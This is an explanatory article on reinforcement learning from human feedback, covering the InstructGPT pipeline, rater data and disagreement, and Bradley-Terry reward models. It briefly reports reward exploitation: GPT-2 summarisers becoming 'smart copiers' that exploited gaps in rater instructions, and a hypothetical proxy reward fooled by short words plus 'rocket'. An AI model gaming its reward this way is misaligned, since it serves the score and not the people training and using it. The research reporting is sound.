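# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: how preference ratings train language models, and whether this is autonomous learning

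## What is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and what problem does it solve?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. With a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, people compare two or more answers to the same request and choose the one they think is best. A second model learns to predict those choices, and its predictions guide further training of the language model. Researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind brought the method into modern machine learning in 2017, using simulated robots and video games. It became widely known after OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT in 2022.

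### What a base model does

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. It generates text by choosing a token, adding it to the sequence and repeating the computation. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to make these predictions from a corpus of web pages, books and code. The corpus usually contains 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to Lambert (2026) in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. The resulting model is called a base model.

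A base model continues text, and an answer is only one of many possible continuations. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, and ran on into executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which was made by training the same base model further, completed the sentence with Bush's name, added the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models gave the right name, but only Tülu 3 gave it in a form that a person asking the question could use.

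Sometimes the continuation misses the request entirely. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, an instruction in French to write a short story about a frog who travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. This is a sensible prediction, since a page with one writing exercise may well contain others. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF, wrote the story. The researchers chose prompts that would show the contrast, and they note that GPT-3 can do such tasks with more careful prompting. They argue that predicting the next token on a web page and following a user's instructions are different objectives, and that making a model bigger does not by itself make it follow instructions.

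### Copying an example and learning from reward

A request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old illustrates the two main ways of closing this gap. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 might respond with theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang.

Supervised learning gives the model an example to copy. A person writes a good answer for a small child, and training raises the probability of each token in that answer, given the request and the tokens before it. Developers repeat this over thousands of requests, a process called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The arithmetic is much the same as in pretraining, but the text now consists of requests followed by the sort of answer the developers want.

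In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer without being given an example and receives a number, called the reward, for that answer. An algorithm then adjusts the model so that highly rewarded answers become more probable and poorly rewarded ones less so. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) describe this as learning "by trial and error" in *Learning through human feedback*. The system being trained is called the policy, which means any rule that gives each possible action a probability. For a language model, the action is the answer, so the policy is the model itself.

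Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to make the average reward as high as possible across all the requests in the training set. Suppose the policy has two possible answers to a request, the lecture on gravity with probability 0.9 and the child's version with probability 0.1, and the rewards are 0 and 1. The average reward is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. If training shifts the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6, the average rises to 0.6. In the usual form of RLHF, the policy gives one answer to each request and receives one reward, whereas in a game it would make a long series of moves and the situation would change after each.

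Copying examples works, and most developers still begin with it, but it has weaknesses that reward can address. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point out that training on human-written text treats an important error, such as an invented fact, the same as a trivial one, such as a poorly chosen synonym. It also pushes the model to imitate every example in the data, including the bad ones. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, add that good example answers are expensive to collect, and that qualities such as tone or politeness rarely have a single correct answer to copy.

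### Easy to recognise, hard to write down

Reinforcement learning needs a reward. A video game's score can serve as one, but nobody has a formula for most of what people want from a language model. To score an explanation of the Moon landing, a programmer could deduct points for long words and add some for mentioning a rocket, but a string of short words that included "rocket" would then score very well. Research on automatic summaries had long relied on a formula of this kind called ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a human-written one, but ROUGE tracks human opinion poorly. When Stiennon and colleagues trained models with a reward learned from human choices, people judged the resulting summaries better than those from models trained to maximise ROUGE.

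*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but can't necessarily demonstrate it. Choosing between two explanations of the Moon landing is a similar task. Lambert compares one that begins with the Apollo program and its "successful lunar landing in 1969" with one in which people build a special rocket, walk around on the Moon and come home safely. Most readers will see at once which explanation suits a six-year-old, though few could state the rule they used to decide.

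OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post on the same work, warned that the method can be only as good as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct. Evaluators may find a long technical argument harder to judge than a children's story.

A more immediate obstacle is the cost of human feedback. Reinforcement learning takes so many attempts that Christiano and colleagues considered it prohibitively expensive to have a person reward each one. They instead collected a modest number of human judgements, trained a model to predict them, and used its predictions as the rewards.

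### The three stages

For language models, this idea became a pipeline with three stages, which Ouyang and colleagues set out in the form that others then copied.

In the first stage, the team hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations of good answers to a varied set of requests. The contractors made up most of the requests themselves, and the rest came from OpenAI's customers. Supervised fine-tuning on the answers to about 13,000 requests produced a model that would at least attempt what the user asked.

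The next stage produces the reward model. For each of about 33,000 requests, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers from best to worst. The team then trained a separate model on these rankings. It takes a request and an answer and returns one number, which is higher for answers that the contractors would probably have ranked higher.

In the last stage, the team trained the policy to increase that number. The policy, which started as the fine-tuned model, answered requests from a further set of about 31,000. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy. The team also applied a KL penalty, which lowered the score when the policy's answer probabilities moved far from the fine-tuned model's. No person labelled anything in this stage. Human judgement influenced it only through the reward model and the starting model, although a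 developer can collect new rankings of the improved model's answers and repeat the process.

### From a backflip to ChatGPT

In 2008 Knox and Stone presented TAMER, a system in which a person scores an agent's actions and the agent learns a reward from the scores, but the tasks were simple. Christiano and colleagues scaled up learning from human feedback in 2017. In their best-known demonstration, an agent learned to do a backflip.

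Hopper, a simulated robot with one leg, began by moving at random. From time to time, a person watched two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. The person could also call a tie or decline to compare them. A neural network called the reward predictor learned to give higher values to the movements people chose, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the robot to increase its predicted reward. Both processes ran at the same time, so new clips showed the robot's latest attempts. After about 900 comparisons, Hopper could do a backflip, land upright and repeat it. The comparisons took less than an hour of a person's time, and the robot trained for about 70 hours of simulated experience.

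The researchers also wrote a reward for the backflip by hand. It multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grew with the robot's height, the work done by its joints and its backward drift. They spent two hours on it and found the resulting flip much less elegant than the one from human feedback. This is a demonstration rather than a controlled comparison, because the researchers both gave the feedback for the backflip and judged the result. The tests on standard tasks are firmer evidence, because the researchers could check the results against a known score hidden from the robot or game player. With 700 comparisons, the method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics tasks. Results on Atari video games were mixed. Human feedback beat a standard algorithm at the driving game Enduro, but the system never learned to clear the first level of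 Qbert.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, using GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Raters picked the best of four continuations of a text. For a change of style, such as a more cheerful tone, 5,000 of these choices were enough, and raters preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 86% of the time. Training was less successful for summaries. After 60,000 choices, the models had become what the team called "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but liked them no better than the first three sentences of the article. The team had told raters to penalise inaccuracy, which copied sentences rarely contain, but had not mentioned copying in the instructions.

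A year later Stiennon and colleagues returned to summaries with larger models, and trained and monitored their raters much more closely. The models summarized Reddit posts, and raters compared the results with summaries written by the people who had posted them. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Part of the advantage came from length, since the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries. But with length held equal, people still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

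In January 2022, InstructGPT extended the method from one task to almost anything a customer might type. Raters preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. ChatGPT followed later that year. OpenAI (2022) reported using InstructGPT's methods with changes to suit conversation. Trainers wrote whole dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative replies. OpenAI also acknowledged that there was "no source of truth" during the reinforcement learning, a weakness because the reward reflected what trainers liked and could not establish whether an answer was right.

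### RLHF in 2026

Post-training is everything that happens to a model after pretraining. In early 2023, much of the interest in post-training was in RLHF, but in the November 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert describes RLHF as one of several parts. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model the format of questions and answers. RLHF and related methods then work on style and on preferences that are hard to quantify. A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for instance by running tests on computer code. Where such a check exists, it provides the source of truth that ChatGPT's training lacked.

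Much of the preference data is now AI feedback, in which a model rather than a person makes the comparison. Lambert observes that work on human preferences continues, but evolves more slowly than the rest of the field and outside the industry's main focus.

One of the two remaining disputes about RLHF concerns what it adds to a model. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that RLHF "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had. The reason given is that the procedure used less than 2% of the computing power and data used in pretraining. Lambert takes a similar view of early post-training, but leaves open whether reinforcement learning on a much larger scale teaches the base model something new or only draws more out of it.

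The other dispute is over whether "autonomous learning" accurately describes this process. No one showed Hopper how to do a backflip. The robot learned the movement over many hours of practice, and a person reviewed only a tiny part of that practice, but the goal came entirely from that person's choices. Leike and colleagues made the same distinction in 2017, when they described their system as separating learning the goal from learning the behaviour that achieves it. With a language model, people supply more than the goal, since they also write the demonstrations and the instructions that raters follow.

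## What do raters judge, and whose preferences are recorded?

Companies publish little about how they collect raters' judgements. Lambert calls this one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and notes that as of 2026 no openly released model comes with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. So OpenAI's 2022 description of InstructGPT is still a standard example.

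### From a request to a stored record

InstructGPT's raters compared answers to 33,000 requests. Customers had typed about four fifths of these into a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, and the contractors wrote the rest. OpenAI told customers in a notice on the page that it might use their text for training. Ouyang and colleagues removed near-duplicates and personal details, and took at most 200 requests from any one customer. Nearly half the requests were for a piece of writing, 12% were open questions and 11% were for ideas. More than 96% of the text was in English.

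Models then wrote between four and nine answers to each request. A language model chooses each token partly at random, so it can answer the same request differently each time. Most of the answers came from fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, and a few from models that had already been through RLHF. Lambert explains that developers generally want ratings of answers from the model in training or a closely related one, because each model has its own writing style.

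The rater first judged each answer separately, giving it a score from 1 to 7 for overall quality and a series of yes-or-no labels, such as whether it ignored the instruction, made up facts, gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgement. The rater then ranked all the answers from best to worst, and could tie answers of similar quality.

Training used only part of this data. The team split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. If a rater ranked answer A first, B and C tied for second, and D last, the team kept five pairs (A over B, A over C, A over D, B over D, and C over D) and discarded the tie between B and C. At 6 to 36 pairs each, 33,000 requests yield roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before ties are removed.

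Each stored comparison contains a request, the preferred answer and the rejected one, but not the rater's reasons or how much better the preferred answer was. As Lambert points out, the preferred answer need not be correct, since it only has to be better than the alternatives the rater saw.

### Scores, rankings and pairs

Training on the scores from 1 to 7 is a problem because people use scales differently, and one rater's 5 may be another's 6. For this reason, a data-labelling specialist who gave a tutorial with Lambert in 2023 advised against relying on individual scores, and observed that most projects compare pairs. Comparing pairs helps because a strict rater and a generous one can still agree that A is better than B.

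Ranking many answers at once saves time, because a rater who reads nine answers produces 36 comparisons. Other projects show two answers and ask how strongly the rater prefers one of them. The AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale for this in its early work. The scale had no midpoint, so raters couldn't declare a tie. Anthropic then recorded only which answer won, discarding the strength of the preference.

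### Judging for someone who is absent

The contractors had not written most of the requests and could not ask the customers what they meant. Ouyang and colleagues told them to infer the user's intention and to skip a request if the task was very unclear. Some requests gave few clues, such as a sample in the paper that consists of the sentence "I like to play Call of Duty" repeated four times. The contractors also couldn't see where an answer would appear, which mattered because text that suits a novel might be out of place on a company's help page.

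The published guidelines for raters filled some of these gaps. They call for answers that are helpful, truthful and harmless, and give examples of each. A helpful answer addresses the question the user meant to ask, even if it was worded wrongly, and does not assume that "the president" means the American one. In borderline cases, raters should choose the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

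These aims can conflict, such as when a user asks for something dangerous. OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when rating answers for training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, which the researchers say were what they really cared about. Ouyang and colleagues concede that perhaps the model's greatest limitation is that it usually follows an instruction even when the result could cause harm.

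The team also gave raters a smaller instruction, to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and this may have had a visible effect too. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspect that raters favoured hedged answers and that the reward model learned this preference, but they did not test the explanation.

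### Why raters disagree

The contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, which rated answers only for evaluation, agreed on 77.3%. Ouyang and colleagues consider these rates quite high for such a complex task, though two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. The rates are close to the 73% agreement among researchers in OpenAI's earlier work on summaries.

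An agreement rate doesn't show why raters disagree. If every comparison has a right answer and each rater independently gets it wrong 16% of the time, two raters will agree on about 73% of comparisons. They will also agree about 73% of the time if raters never make mistakes but are unanimous on 45% of comparisons and evenly divided on the rest. In the first case, a developer could reduce the disagreement by training the raters better or taking a majority vote, but in the second, a majority vote would hide a real division. We can't tell from InstructGPT's data which case is closer to the truth, because the team had only one contractor label most of the comparisons to save money.

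*Beyond Consensus* (2026) divides the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the raters. Raters may disagree because a request is ambiguous (data), because the rating screen is confusing (task), or because they make mistakes or differ in taste and background (raters). These sources can combine, as when people from different groups interpret an ambiguous sentence differently.

To find out how common each cause is, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Diverging Preferences*, 2024) examined two existing datasets in which several people had rated the same answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. After setting aside cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, they found that raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

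The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and noted the likely causes, often more than one per case. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. For example, one model wrote 356 words about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, another wrote 53, and raters disagreed about which answer they preferred. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32% of cases, respectively. In about a fifth of cases, the request had two reasonable interpretations and each answer followed a different one. Factual errors or broken text contributed to 14% and 24% of cases, respectively, because some raters miss an error or consider it less serious than others do.

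Disagreements over safety look more like differences in values. In one case, a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one answer listed some while the other rejected the idea. Safety played a part in 16% of the MultiPref disagreements and none of those sampled from HelpSteer2. These percentages are rough because the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes. Still, they suggest that differences in taste explain more of the disagreement than raters' carelessness does, and that most of those differences concern style rather than morals or politics.

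### What the recorded choices reward

Even a careful choice is hard to interpret, because two answers usually differ in many ways at once. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) compares this to a student choosing Brown University over Penn State. People assume that small classes influenced the choice and alphabetical order did not, but the choice alone doesn't rule out alphabetical order. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people in each, the researchers showed participants a plain-language description of what a model had inferred from their choices and let them correct it. These corrections, which a standard rating task doesn't allow, helped the model predict later choices.

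Patterns in raters' preferences emerge over thousands of choices. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for them in seven widely used preference datasets. They trained a small neural network to break the difference between two answers into a few recurring features, and had a language model describe each feature in words. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant. An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI*, uses a language model to compress a set of ratings into written principles, then tests whether a model given only those principles can reproduce the ratings.

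Across the seven datasets, raters tended to prefer direct answers and structured formatting, such as headings and lists. Many other preferences were specific to one dataset. In HH-RLHF, a collection of ratings that Anthropic released in 2022, raters were 14 percentage points less likely to choose an answer that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question. They were also 14 points less likely to choose one that complied with a violent or illegal request. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred in data from the discussion site Reddit, but less likely in HH-RLHF. Developers often combine such datasets, and may be training a model on conflicting preferences without knowing it.

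A pattern in the choices can also be misleading. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. The raters were probably not hostile to environmentalism, since three quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. A reward model could still learn to give lower scores to any answer that emphasises sustainability, even where it is relevant. The analysis is based on correlations and excludes questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics. Its features also achieved only about two thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing when predicting which answer raters would choose.

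Preference data may also have little effect on attitudes that the ratings do not address. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Aligning to What?* with a method from the study of language attitudes. They gave models pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in Standard American English, and measured which personality traits and jobs each model predicted for the writer. Llama 3 8B, a base model from Meta, associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral traits with Standard American English.

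Training on HH-RLHF barely changed this pattern with any of the three training methods the researchers used. Two other preference datasets and a version of HH-RLHF translated into African American English also made little difference. Associations with explicit mentions of race were easier to change. The researchers conclude that current methods are inadequate for this kind of hidden bias. A narrower conclusion is safer, because they trained only a small set of added parameters and the preference data was not collected to correct attitudes to dialect.

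### Whose preferences?

Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure aligns InstructGPT with the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)", and not with human values in any broader sense.

The recorded preferences are most obviously those of the contractors, whom OpenAI hired through Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Of the nineteen who answered a survey about themselves, about a fifth were Filipino, another fifth Bangladeshi and 17% American. Roughly three quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and almost nine in ten had a university degree. OpenAI kept the group of contractors small so that researchers could stay in close contact with each person.

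The researchers' preferences influenced the ratings through hiring as well as instructions. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the team looked for about 75% agreement with its own judgements. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive requests and named the cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech. Magee, Arora and Munn (2022) argue in *Structured Like a Language Model* that a process like this passes the researchers' judgements on to the model through the people they select and instruct.

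The evaluation-only group is a partial check because its members had not taken the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training contractors did, so the model had not merely learned the quirks of 40 people. But they came from the same two companies, so their agreement is weak evidence about people whom neither company would recruit.

Customers also had an influence, because their requests determined what the raters judged. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees, which skewed the group towards those employees' social circles. Ouyang and colleagues add that the average preference may sometimes be the wrong target. For example, when a text mainly affects a minority group, that group's views might deserve more weight.

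### Recruiting a wider range of people

Later projects have recruited more varied raters, as these figures from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) show. PRISM is a 2024 dataset of conversations, many about values and controversial subjects. Community Alignment is the team's own dataset, with raters from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

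| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Raters per request | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 requests |

A diverse group of raters is of limited use if the answers they compare are all alike. Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, a religious rater can only choose among those, and the choice will be recorded as a preference for secular comfort.

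To measure the problem, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 15,000 people from the same five countries. For everyday requests, participants chose between answers written to reflect traditional values, secular values, personal freedom, or economic and physical security. Opinions varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular values and personal freedom. Only 41% of the people surveyed fell within that range. When a model wrote four answers in the usual way, at least one reflected traditional values in just 15% of cases.

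To fix this, the researchers asked a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", and the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%. They also tested whether training could teach a model a particular set of values. Models trained on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, did little better than chance against untrained ones. Models trained on the deliberately varied answers won about 70% to 90% of the time. A language model replaced the human raters in this test, so the results show what a model could learn from such data, not how real people would have chosen.

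When each person gives many ratings, researchers can separate individual tastes from the overall average. Most raters in the Community Alignment dataset preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. A model trained on the average would give lists to that minority too.

### Ratings from ordinary users

Chatbot users can often mark an answer with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. This rates a single answer, so it does not fit the usual record of a winning and a losing answer, although some training methods can use it directly. ChatGPT has also shown users two answers and asked which they prefer. Lambert notes that some developers use such feedback to train later models and others only to compare existing ones, depending on the application.

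Unlike contractors, users who rate answers to their own requests know what they meant. But they get no instructions or screening, and they may rate an answer highly because it matches their views. Lambert credits John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with prompting the question of whether the person who writes a request should also judge the answers.

Data from LMArena, a public website where visitors enter a request and vote between two models' answers, give some idea of what unpaid users reward. Movva and colleagues found that the visitors' strongest preference was against refusals, which were 31 percentage points less likely to win. Many of the refused requests were for toxic material, and visitors overwhelmingly chose the answer that supplied it. A reward model trained on these votes scored 8.9% on a safety test on which guessing would score 25%. When the researchers overruled visitors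 by reversing the votes in the 1,000 comparisons that showed this pattern most strongly, the score rose to 46.2%, with no loss on other tests.

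## How does a reward model turn ratings into a score?

Preference data record which answer raters preferred, but reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer, including answers no rater has seen. Most reward models convert these preferences into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

In the original version, each item has a positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. A neural network can output any number, positive or negative, so developers write each strength as e^r, where r is the score. The formula then becomes:

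P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature" and says it remained in use because it worked in early RLHF.

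### The loss

For each stored comparison, the reward model scores both answers to the request x. A formula called the loss then measures how badly those scores predicted the rater's choice:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

If the preferred answer scores 1 point higher, the model assigns the rater's choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the preferred answer scores 1 point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss, which pushes the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down. The push is proportional to the probability the model assigned to the rejected answer, so it is 0.73 in the second case and 0.27 in the first.

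When raters disagree, the loss also keeps the gap between the scores from growing without limit. Suppose 73% of raters prefer A to B. With a gap of 1, the average loss is 0.58. It rises to 0.69 if the gap shrinks to 0, and to 0.86 if it grows to 3, because each choice of B then has a loss of more than 3. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability that a rater prefers A matches the share of raters who do.

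InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair of answers had the same score gap, that gap would have to be about 1.63 to produce this rate of agreement. A gap of about 0.97 would be too small, because it predicts that each rater chooses the higher-scoring answer with probability 0.726, and two such raters would agree only 60% of the time (0.726² + 0.274²).

Some developers have changed the loss to use more of what raters report. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score gap when raters strongly preferred one answer. A margin of 3 raises the loss for a gap of 1 from 0.31 to 2.13, which trains the model to score the two answers much further apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

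### Only differences matter

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. Scores of 2 and 1 imply a 73% chance that a rater prefers the first answer, and so do scores of 102 and 101. The constant can even vary from one request to another, because raters only compare answers to the same request. If a poem scores 4 and a recipe scores 2, nothing in the preference data implies that the poem is better.

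Zeng, Viano and colleagues note in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) that many reward functions fit the same data equally well, and that fixing the score of a reference answer removes the ambiguity. Ouyang and colleagues did something similar before the reinforcement learning stage, shifting all the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

### How developers build the model

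A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. As a language model reads text, it converts each token into a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. The list has 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 12,288 in the largest GPT-3. The last layer normally turns this list into a probability for every possible next token. Developers replace that layer with one that multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds the results to give a single number. The model reads the request and the answer, and the number it produces at the final token is the score.

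If training changed only the new weights, it would be ordinary logistic regression on the differences between two lists, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out. But developers usually train the whole network, so the lists change too.

Ouyang and colleagues built their reward model from a model they had already fine-tuned on demonstrations. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion. They used the smaller size because it saved computing power and because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

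They also found that shuffling all the pairs together made the model overfit in a single pass through the data, meaning that it fitted the training examples at the expense of new ones. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs, so the model adjusted to the same answer up to eight separate times. The team instead processed all the pairs from one request together and averaged their losses. The model then had to read each of the nine answers only once, and its predictions on new comparisons improved considerably.

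Most developers still make only one pass through the preference data to avoid overfitting. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that further passes sometimes helped, so this rule may be too strict.

### How well the score predicts raters

To test whether the reward model had learned only its own raters' habits, Ouyang and colleagues divided the contractors into five groups. They trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, rotating until each group had been left out. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by raters in the training groups and 69.6% by raters in the group left out. The small drop suggests that most of what the models learned was common to the contractors, although OpenAI had hired all of them in the same way.

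Whether 72.4% is a good result depends on how much of the raters' disagreement is error. If all of it is error, a perfect model would predict about 84% of choices, and these models fell well short. If all of it comes from comparisons that divide raters evenly, no model could predict more than about 73%, and these models nearly reached that limit.

### What the formula assumes

Zeng and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry formula from an account of how people choose. In this account, every answer has a fixed score, the same for all raters, but a rater's impression of it is off by a random amount. If these errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the chance that answer A makes a better impression than answer B is exactly σ(r(A) − r(B)).

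Real errors are often not independent. A rater who dislikes bullet points, for example, will mark down every answer that uses them.

A single scale also forces comparisons to be consistent. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the two score gaps of 1 add up to 2, so the model must predict that A beats C 88% of the time. The scores can't represent circular preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when a different quality decides each comparison. For example, A may be more accurate than B, B clearer than C, and C friendlier than A. If each of these preferences holds 70% of the time, the best the model can do is give all three answers the same score and predict 50% for each comparison, because the gaps around a circle must sum to zero. One alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, drops the single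 score and treats training as a game between two players.

### When raters differ in kind

The simplest way to account for differences between raters is to give each one a reliability, β, and replace the predicted probability with σ(β × gap). With a gap of 1, a rater with a β of 2 chooses the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time, and a rater with a β of 0.5 does so 62% of the time. Liu, Shi and Sun describe several methods of this kind, including some that let reliability vary by subject, since a rater may be reliable on cooking but not on law. These methods still assume one correct ranking, which some raters follow more closely than others.

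Raters with different tastes or needs are harder to accommodate. Suppose a user asks for a snack idea, and 80% of raters mildly prefer a peanut butter sandwich to sliced apple. The other 20% are allergic to peanuts. The sandwich wins 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it about 1.4 points higher. The model would learn the same gap if nobody had an allergy and every rater chose the sandwich 80% of the time. According to research cited in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), Bradley-Terry training on such data amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option points for each rival it beats, regardless of how much each voter cares.

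Collecting more pairs doesn't reveal the hidden groups. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify the mix of preferences among raters, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. For example, if half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50. The pairs also split 50–50 if all six possible rankings are equally common. Full rankings distinguish the two cases, because B never comes first in the first case but comes first a third of the time in the second. InstructGPT's contractors produced full rankings, but the loss used them only as pairs.

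With richer data, a developer can train a reward model that also takes information about the rater as input and scores the same response differently for different people. Liu, Shi and Sun argue that the harder problem is deciding what to estimate. The target could be an average over everyone, the preferences of one group, those of one person, or a compromise that no group finds very bad. Statistics can help establish whether the data are sufficient for a given target, but choosing the target is partly a question of fairness.

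Wang and colleagues instead predict a range of scores for each answer. Their model refines random noise into a score, and repeating this 32 times shows how widely the plausible scores vary. They tested it on answers that several people had rated from 0 to 4. The model's scores formed separate clusters for 63% of the answers that received both high and low ratings, but also for 38% of those whose ratings were within a point of each other, so the clusters are only a rough guide to disagreement. The spread of scores still helps identify likely errors. On one set of helpfulness comparisons, excluding the 30% where the model's predictions were least certain raised its accuracy from 81% to 88%.

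### Reward models that reason before judging

A model that outputs only a score cannot check an answer step by step. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that such models therefore tend to rely on surface patterns, such as detail or a polite tone, even when these are irrelevant.

A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In the usual design, it reads the request and two answers, writes a critique, and then picks A or B. For a mathematics problem, the critique might check each step of the solution, and for a dangerous request, it might consider what the user intends. Su, Pan and colleagues explain in *RM-OPD* (2026) that developers often train these models with a form of RLVR. The model receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the recorded preference and 0 if it doesn't.

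This reward ignores the quality of the critique, so a model gets the full reward even if it reaches the right verdict by bad reasoning. Training on one subject can also reduce accuracy on another. When Su and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge mathematics, its accuracy rose from 87% to 96% on mathematics but fell from 72% to 69% on safety. They got better results by training a separate specialist for each subject and then training one model to match the specialists' token probabilities. This matching gives the model feedback on every word of the critique.

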